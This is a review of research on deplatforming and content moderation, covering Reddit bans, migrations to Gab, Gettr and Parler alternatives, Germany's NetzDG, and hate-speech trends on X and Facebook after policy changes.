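### Communities that moved to their own websites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a banned community moves. It follows two communities from Reddit to their own websites, using public posts from Reddit and the new sites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that critics called racist and Islamophobic. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, many of whom blame women and feminism.

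Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. It stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020 and banned the forum four months later. One study compared the 120 days before each forum's effective closure with the 120 days after it.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Users who posted, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Users who posted, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
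| Posts and comments, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Estimated drop in daily posts at the time of the move | 55% | 73% |

Both communities lost most of their active users, and fewer new people joined. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the bans significantly reduced activity. Activity did fall in the first weeks, but it then grew on both new sites. Over the full 120 days, even with fewer users, The_Donald had only about 10% fewer posts than before the ban, and Incels had about 15% more. These totals are rough because the Reddit archive has gaps, and the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 increased activity on The_Donald's new site.

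Part of the reason is that the most active members were the most likely to move. The researchers found 8,651 usernames on both r/The_Donald and its new site, and 286 on both the Incels subreddit and its new site. These people had posted far more on Reddit than the average member, but they typically posted less after the move. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the ban did not make a dedicated core more active. The evidence is not conclusive, because people selected when they are most active tend to post less later even without a ban.

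The_Donald also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and "leftists", the share that Perspective scored above 0.80 for severe toxicity rose by 0.9 percentage points, to 42% above the earlier average, though the increase shrank over time. The share also rose by about a third among users whom the researchers could match, so the departure of milder members does not explain all of the increase. For Incels, the change in toxicity was too small to distinguish from chance.

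The move may not have made The_Donald's members more extreme. Reddit had restricted the forum's visibility in June 2019 over violent comments, so the forum's moderators had good reason to delete the worst posts. Members may have already held the same views and written them more openly once Reddit could no longer punish the forum.

That earlier restriction also gave the community time to prepare. Its moderators built the new website in 2019 and advertised it at the top of the subreddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms intending to ban a community do so early, before it has enough members to survive on its own. However, a platform that acts early has less evidence that the community deserves a ban.

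### Suspended users on Gab and Gettr

Suspended individuals also move to other platforms, as banned groups do. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) looked for users of Gab, a lightly moderated network, whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended. They started from 29 million Gab posts, searched Twitter and Reddit for suspended accounts with the same names as the Gab accounts, and trained a classifier to judge whether two accounts belonged to the same person. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time. The academic researchers used public archives because Twitter's rules required them to delete their own copies of tweets from suspended accounts.

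About 59% of the former Twitter users whose timing the researchers could check, and 76% of the former Reddit users, joined Gab only after they had stopped posting on the other site. They posted more per day on Gab, but their average number of followers fell 98%, from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab. A few very popular users could account for much of the Twitter average, so the typical user may have lost less.

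About 60% of the people who came from Twitter were slightly less toxic on Gab, although Ali and colleagues summarise their results as an increase in toxicity. Another 20% became much more toxic, and toxicity rose more generally among the former Reddit users. The researchers did not know why the platforms had suspended any of these accounts, and some may have been spammers. They could also find only people who kept their old names, who may have been the keenest to recover their followers.

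A later study of Gettr, another alternative to Twitter, found less difference between banned and other users. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 15 million Gettr posts with 12 million tweets. Gettr users whom Twitter had banned posted similar content to those who still used both platforms, but they were more likely to stay on Gettr. A ban may therefore strengthen a rival site by supplying it with users who can't go back to Twitter, even if it doesn't change what they write.

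### When a whole platform goes offline

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Parler was largely unavailable from 11 January to 25 February. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, used the shutdown to test whether its users gave up on fringe social networks or moved to another one. Their data came from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it record their internet use, and included visits by people who read without posting.

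They compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe sites instead, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. After matching, the sample had 400 desktop users and 596 mobile users.

| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
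| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users seem to have replaced it almost completely with other fringe sites. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest fall in overall use. It also counted visits rather than hateful posts, and covered only a few weeks of exceptional political tension, when many people were looking for news on such sites. Parler's users had already chosen a fringe platform, so they were probably more willing to try another than most people who lose a Facebook group.

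A campaign against a single forum had a larger effect. HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities*, a reprint of a research paper, describes how a hate forum suffered outages for several weeks and part of its activity moved to Telegram. Once the campaigners lost interest, the forum came back, but with about half its previous activity. About 87% of its casual users and half of its core members had left. It also attracted newcomers, who became more toxic during their first weeks. The researchers measured the forum itself, so some of the lost activity may have continued elsewhere.

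Links between groups make such moves easier. Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology*, mapped clusters of hateful groups on several networks, including Facebook and its Russian rival VKontakte. When one platform bans a cluster, its members can use their links to other clusters to regroup, sometimes on another platform and later back on the first. In the Parler study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hate groups can withstand uncoordinated action against only some of the platforms they use, and they suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once. The map shows that groups can re-form, but it doesn't measure how much of their audience follows them. The results from Gab suggest that very little of it may.

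### A smaller audience and a more extreme remainder

Bans often leave a group with fewer members, and sometimes with more hostile ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on both changes, and few studies measure them in the same units. In their Reddit study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether half as many posts from users who are each 10% more "toxic" would be desirable. If harm depended only on how many people see hateful posts, researchers could calculate

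hateful views = users × posts per user × hateful share of posts × views per post

Halving the number of posts and raising the hateful share by 10% would reduce views of hateful posts by 45%, if each post had as many readers as before.

For The_Donald, it is uncertain even whether the number of toxic posts rose or fell. Combining the immediate 55% drop in posts with the 42% rise in toxicity gives 36% fewer toxic posts. Combining the post totals for the full 120 days with the same rise in toxicity gives about 28% more. Both figures are rough, because the researchers measured toxicity only in posts about certain targets and the rise did not stay at its initial level. But they show that the result can depend on how long a study follows a community.

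The size of a user's audience can matter more than how often they post or how much of what they post is hateful. If a user moved from Twitter to Gab with the average loss of followers, posted twice as often and tripled the hateful share of their posts, their followers would receive, in total, about 13% as many hateful posts as before. This calculation counts every follower equally, but someone worried mainly about violence may care more about a few committed followers who encourage each other than about 7,000 casual readers.

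To add up the two effects properly, researchers would need to follow the same people across every site they use, including private channels, and compare them with similar people no platform had banned. They would also need to know what both groups read and wrote, and score it with a classifier that works equally well on each site. Thomas and Wahedi had views and hate scores, but only from Facebook. The Parler study covered many sites, but not what people saw there. A panel like Nielsen's that also recorded the posts on people's screens, with their consent, would come closest.

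Such a study would also have to run for years, because bans can end. Parler was back after six weeks, and X has reinstated accounts that Twitter had suspended. A returning user may recover old followers, bring new ones from another site, or find that most of the audience has left. None of the studies above followed suspended people long enough to show which outcome is most common.

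## What happened when laws and companies changed the amount of moderation

A law or a new company policy can change moderation for everyone on a platform at once. This may have effects that studies of single deletions miss, such as people writing milder posts because everyone around them does. But good comparison groups are hard to find, because no part of the platform keeps the old rules. Starting in 2017, Germany pushed platforms to remove more posts, while X and Meta later chose to remove fewer.

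### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Over a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and online hatred of them grew. The German parliament responded with the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which became law in October 2017. Its penalties took effect on 1 January 2018. The law required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to give users an easy way to report illegal posts. The networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a report and decide less clear cases within seven days.

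The maximum fine was €50 million, according to *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024). *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) gives it as €5 million, probably the limit for individuals rather than companies.

The law was milder in practice than one might expect from the larger figure. Regulators could fine a platform for running its complaints system badly or publishing a faulty report, but not for a single wrong decision. By September 2021 only one fine had taken legal effect, €5 million against Facebook for errors in its transparency report. The law also didn't require platforms to search for illegal posts themselves. On Twitter, users who reported a tweet under the law had to choose the section of the criminal code that it broke and acknowledge that false reports violated Twitter's rules. Andres and Slivko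 suspect that this discouraged many people from reporting tweets this way.

Twitter received nearly 500,000 reports in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets, or about one for every ten reports, although several people may have reported the same tweet.

### Tweets about refugees after the law

Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee" and scored them for toxicity with Perspective. They reasoned that the law should affect people who wrote toxic tweets more than people who did not. They therefore compared the quarter of users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law with everyone else:

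effect = change among toxic users − change among other users

If the toxic users' average score fell from 0.55 to 0.46 while other users' average fell from 0.33 to 0.31, the effect would be the difference between the two falls, a reduction of 0.07. The study's actual estimate was a reduction of 0.073, which is 19% of the average score before the law. That is about the difference between Perspective's scores for a demand that "refugee scum" leave Germany (0.92) and a demand that "these refugees" leave (0.84). The second demand might still break a hate speech rule, so a fall in toxicity does not always mean less hate speech.

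The 19% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the toxic users by their earlier toxicity. Suppose someone's tweets about refugees average 0.4 for toxicity over the years, but the three they wrote before the law came during an angry week and averaged 0.6. This person would count as a toxic user and would probably have returned to 0.4 without any law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues show that the two groups followed similar trends until the law, but this does not rule out such a return to normal. They used the whole period before the law to choose the toxic users, so the return would appear just when that period ended. Toxicity did begin to fall in the last quarter of 2017, before regulators could impose fines.

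Their second comparison avoids this problem because it does not select users by toxicity. It looks at followers of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees. These followers' tweets became 5% less toxic relative to other users' tweets. The fall was also less lasting, since toxicity jumped in early 2019, when a refugee stood trial for the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl.

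Neither result can show whether users changed their behaviour, because Twitter's archive contains only tweets that are still online. Suppose a user writes nine tweets that score 0.4 and one that scores 0.9, for an average of 0.45. If Twitter deletes the last one, the average of the surviving tweets falls to 0.40, even though the user's behaviour hasn't changed. The average also falls to 0.40 if the user fears a deletion and tones that tweet down to 0.4.

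Some evidence suggests that deletion was not the only cause. After the law, both the toxic users and the AfD's followers had more surviving tweets about refugees, whereas deleting many toxic tweets should by itself have left the toxic users with fewer. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also point out that deleting a toxic tweet can prevent toxic replies, and that Twitter may have shown toxic tweets to fewer people. They conclude that they cannot separate these causes with their data.

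People did not leave the moderated platforms. Visits to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube grew relative to visits to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia by more in Germany than in 35 other wealthy countries. Based on this comparison, the law increased the four platforms' users by an estimated 8%. This can be consistent with the browser extension experiment, in which people with less toxic feeds spent less time on Facebook, because a platform can gain users while each spends less time there. The 8% estimate is less certain than its margin of error suggests, because only one country had the law and anything else that made Germans use social media more would also have raised the estimate.

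### Germany compared with Austria

Andres and Slivko compared Twitter users in Germany with users in Austria, where the law did not apply. They took followers of the AfD and of a similar Austrian party, the Freedom Party (FPÖ), and used their profiles to work out where they lived. This left 1,337 users. Twitter's own hate speech rule applied in both countries, so a fall in hate speech in Germany alone would suggest that the law caused it.

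In Germany, the intensity of hate in tweets about migration and religion fell by about two percentage points relative to the comparison group. The number of original hateful tweets fell by 10%, or about one insulting tweet per user every two months. Tweets on other subjects did not change, which makes it less likely that the German users had just become calmer.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Andres and Slivko found that intensity fell by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found a fall of 0.08 among AfD followers and 0.33 among the most toxic quarter of users. The smaller effect is more credible because both studies found it using different comparison groups and without selecting users by their past toxicity.

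The Austrian comparison has problems of its own. The FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, just before the German penalties took effect, and its followers may have begun to write differently because their party was in power. The researchers collected the lists of followers in May 2020, so anyone Twitter had suspended by then was missing. The law may also have affected Austrians, because a platform normally checks a reported post against its own rules first and deletes it worldwide if it breaks them. The platform blocks the post only in Germany if it breaks German law but not the platform's rules. Andres and Slivko found signs of an effect on users outside Germany, which would make their estimate too low. Like Jiménez Durán and colleagues, they could not separate the effect of deletion from that of self-censorship.

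### Attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also tested whether the law reduced violence. They used 10,080 anti-refugee incidents that two German organisations had recorded, mostly from police data. These included 7,814 cases of damage to refugees' homes, 1,693 assaults and 153 arson attacks. To measure exposure to far-right social media, they worked out how many people in each of 4,466 municipalities followed the AfD's Facebook page.

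After the law, the number of incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure. If two towns would otherwise have had 100 incidents each, and one was a standard deviation more exposed, the more exposed one would have had 99. This compares places and does not measure how many attacks the law prevented nationwide. The percentage is also approximate, because the researchers used a transformation of the counts that gives accurate percentages when counts are large, but more than half of the municipalities had no incidents in four years. The true proportional fall could therefore be larger.

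To estimate the law's national effect, the researchers combined data from 21 other countries into a "synthetic" Germany whose hate crime had followed a similar path before the law. Afterward, the real Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the synthetic one, counting crimes against all groups. But Germany's refugee crisis was unusual, so hate crime might have fallen faster there than elsewhere as the crisis passed, even without the law. The comparison between municipalities is less affected by this problem because the crisis was ending everywhere in Germany.

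To learn why less online hate might mean fewer attacks, the researchers read descriptions of all the incidents and checked how many people took part. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. They take this as evidence that the law made it harder to coordinate attacks online. Survey data showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, so changed attitudes are a less likely explanation.

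The evidence for coordination is indirect. Nobody observed attackers using Facebook to plan attacks, and people may also attack in groups because they encourage each other in person. The evidence linking the law to the attacks is also incomplete, because the researchers measured toxicity on Twitter but exposure mainly on Facebook, where they could not collect users' posts. They got similar results, though, when they measured exposure through the AfD's Twitter followers.

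### Posts and views on X after its sale

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company cut its staff and began hiding many hateful posts that it might previously have removed. Critics have since counted more hate on X, while the company has pointed to how few views such posts get. Both can be right, because total views depend on how many posts there are and how many people see each one.

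| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts a day | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Posts that the platform hides | 0 | 900 |
| Views of each visible post | 400 | 400 |
| Views of each hidden post | – | 40 |
| Views of hateful posts a day | 400,000 | 276,000 |

Hateful posts rise by 50%, but views of them fall by 31%. Views fall only if the platform recognises enough of the posts. If it hid only 300 of the 1,500, views would rise by 23% to 492,000. To keep views from rising, it would have to hide about 556, or 37%. Before the sale, Twitter removed at most about a fifth of hateful tweets. X might find more, since platforms usually hide posts at a lower score than they require for deletion.

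The audit by Tonneau and colleagues covers one day, about five weeks before Twitter was sold. Repeating it would show whether the hateful share of tweets has grown since then, but researchers no longer have the data access it required.

Outsiders therefore often count posts in small samples. Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, reports that violent threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates on X rose fivefold before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The count comes from CCDH, the campaign group whose tests of removal appear earlier. It covers threats, not hate speech. Candidates also attract more replies of every kind as an election approaches, so the rise would mean much less if total replies had grown fourfold.

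### Facebook comments after Meta's changes

The best-known numbers on Meta have the same issue. In June 2026 CCDH published *Safety Off*, which compares Facebook comments from the six months before and after January 2025, when Meta narrowed its hate speech rule and its automatic enforcement. CCDH collected nearly eight million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the US House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reports that language models then labelled comments that seemed to break Meta's current rules. Because CCDH applied the current rules to both periods, the change in the rules' wording cannot by itself explain the difference.

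Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000. Much of the coverage, including Social Media Today's, reports this fourfold rise but omits the total number of comments. That total also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The last two columns of the table show CCDH's counts divided by these totals.

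| Kind of comment | Before | After | Growth in number | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | – | – |

The hateful share of comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, not four times. If the share had stayed the same, the growth in comments would have raised the number of hateful ones to about 17,600. The other 12,400 came from the higher share. Bullying grew only as fast as comments overall. One possible reason is that bullying is hard to detect with software without knowing the people involved, so Meta may not have been removing much of it automatically before.

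Members of Congress received four times as many hateful comments under their posts, but the rise had at least two causes. Besides changing its moderation, Meta had stopped limiting political posts in people's feeds and begun to recommend more of them, which probably explains part of the growth in comments. Some of the new readers may have been political opponents of the members, which could have raised the hateful share of comments even if moderation had stayed the same.

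Ynetnews reports that CCDH's classifier used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 and was about 79% accurate in manual checks. This probably means that about 79% of the flagged comments that people checked did break the rules, because a classifier that was wrong about 21% of all comments would have flagged far more than about 1% of them. If the 79% applies to both periods, the growth figures stay the same.

The number of errors could instead have grown with the number of comments. If 21% of the 30,000 flagged comments were mistakes, the classifier wrongly flagged 6,300 of 5.6 million comments. At the same error rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 2,500 in the earlier period, leaving 4,400 hateful comments then and 23,700 later. The hateful share would then have roughly doubled, and CCDH's figures would understate the rise. The figures could overstate it only if the comments changed in a way that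 misled the classifier more often, for example if people swore more in the first months of Donald Trump's second term.

The sample is a bigger limitation. The 100 members with the most followers are among the most argued-over people in the country, so comments on their posts are not typical of Facebook. CCDH also had no comparison group, such as comments about the same politicians on a platform that had not changed its rules. Like the German studies, it could count only comments that were still online, so the rise may mean people wrote more hate, Facebook deleted less of it, or both.

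The Jerusalem Post reports that antisemitic comments aimed at members of Congress on Facebook rose from an average of 6.5 a day before 4 February 2025 to nearly 30 a day from then until 7 April. The sudden jump fits a change in Facebook's systems better than a gradual change in opinion. But it came four weeks after Meta announced its new policy, and it may also reflect the larger audience for political posts.

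Meta told WIRED that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", and that it could not respond to CCDH's claims without seeing the whole report. *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the company also denied that its changes increased antisemitic content. But comments on the posts of 100 politicians account for a tiny share of the views used to measure prevalence, so hate could rise sharply in those comments without noticeably changing the overall figure. If Meta meant only that prevalence did not rise during 2025, its statement also leaves out the more useful comparison with 2024.

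Other figures from Meta show that enforcement did fall. Ynetnews reports that Meta's systems automatically removed 35 million pieces of content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. CCDH attributes the increase in abuse to this drop in enforcement. The timing is consistent with that, but some of the 17.8 million items no longer removed must have been harmless or newly allowed, since Meta was partly aiming to reduce mistakes.

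Many of CCDH's example comments disappeared from Facebook hours before CCDH published the report. If Meta removed them, then they broke even its new rules, and its systems had missed them or left them up for about a year. Similarly, in 2023 X hid or otherwise acted on posts soon after CCDH publicised them.

### How deleting toxic posts changes the debate

Critics of moderation object that deleting hateful posts also removes opinions. This would happen even with a perfect classifier. If people discuss immigration more angrily than tax, deleting every toxic post removes a larger share of the discussion of immigration.

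Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this effect using five million political tweets from a representative sample of American users. They turned each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that tweets expressing similar ideas have similar numbers. They then removed the toxic tweets and measured how far the whole collection had shifted, using a formula called the Bhattacharyya distance. With only one number per tweet, the formula is

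D = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) + ½ ln((σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation before deletion, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those after it. The first part grows when the average opinion or subject shifts, and the second grows when the range of subjects widens or narrows. If deletion moves the average from 0.50 to 0.46 and the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.19, D is about 0.0053 + 0.0007, or 0.006. Deleting tweets at random would leave the average and standard deviation almost unchanged, so D would be close to zero.

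To interpret this number, the researchers sorted the tweets into 67 topics and calculated how many topics they would have to delete to cause the same shift. Removing all tweets that Perspective scored above 0.8 was comparable to removing four topics at random, and caused about 20% of the largest shift possible from deleting the same number of tweets. The average meaning moved and the range of subjects narrowed. Habibi and colleagues found similar effects with other toxicity classifiers and with German and Italian tweets.

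Part of this shift could come from losing the insults themselves, which few people would regret. To check, the researchers adjusted the numbers to remove the effect of each tweet's toxicity. Deleting the toxic tweets still shifted the collection, so the deletions also removed subjects and opinions, not only insults.

They then had a language model rewrite the toxic tweets instead of deleting them. In one example, it replaced an obscenity aimed at tens of millions of voters with a statement of strong disagreement, but kept the accusation that they had voted for something racist. Rewriting made the tweets less toxic and changed the collection of tweets less than deletion did.

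Rewriting suits rude political arguments better than hate speech, because the message of hate speech is often hostile in itself. A polite version of "Norwegians should keep out of our town" would still call for excluding people by nationality. Classifiers might also be more likely to miss it, as they are with the calmly worded texts in *SoftHateBench*. A platform that rewrote posts without users' consent would also be publishing words they had not chosen. A milder option is to suggest new wording before someone posts, similar to Twitter's prompts asking people to reconsider offensive replies.

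The size of the distortion also depends on what a platform deletes. Tweets that score above 0.8 on Perspective include much swearing and political abuse that no hate speech rule bans. Removing only hate speech would delete fewer tweets and would probably shift the debate less. However, Twitter had already moderated the tweets, so the study measures the effect of further deletions, not the full effect of moderation.

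The measure would count the deletion of every call to attack refugees as a distortion, just as it would count the loss of a debate about asylum law. Habibi and colleagues do not claim that all content should stay up. They hold everyone's behaviour constant, but on a real platform deletion could add opinions as well as remove them, because people might rewrite their posts and others might join a discussion that had become less hostile.

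Germany provides a rough test of what happens when people can react to moderation. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared the subjects of a million German tweets from before and after the NetzDG, not just those about refugees. Tweets about terrorism and about Turkey and refugees became less common, while tweets about antisemitism, feminism and neo-Nazis became more common. In tweets about refugees, relative to other users, toxic users wrote less about rape and Nazi comparisons and more about integration and freedom of speech. The researchers found no strong rise in complaints about censorship.

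These changes are consistent with the kind of shift that Habibi and colleagues measured, but the law may not have caused them. The comparison of topics had no control group, and refugees would probably have become a less prominent topic anyway as fewer arrived.

### Legal comments that disappeared

Critics of the NetzDG also feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. A 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that most of the comments that disappeared from the pages it studied in Germany, France and Sweden were legal. We should expect some of this even if platforms make no mistakes, so the finding is weaker evidence of excessive removal than it sounds.

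Suppose a news page gets 1,000 comments. Four are illegal, and another 16 are legal but break the platform's hate speech rule. The platform deletes exactly those 20, and users delete 20 harmless comments of their own. Of the 40 deleted comments, 36 (90%) were legal, even though the platform applied the law and its rule without error. The people who run a page can delete comments too, which raises the number further.

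The report is better evidence that illegal speech is a small part of what is removed, and that platform rules restrict far more than the law does. To show that the NetzDG caused excessive removal, researchers would have to compare the legal share of removed comments before and after the law, or between countries with and without it. Most of the removed comments were also legal in France and Sweden, where there was no equivalent law, which suggests that the NetzDG was not the main reason legal comments were removed in Germany.

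Twitter received about ten reports under the law for every tweet it removed, which is also some evidence against indiscriminate deletion, but this ratio does not show whether it removed the right tweets. The German government's own evaluation in 2020 was broadly positive but lacked the data to assess the quality of platforms' decisions, according to Andres and Slivko.
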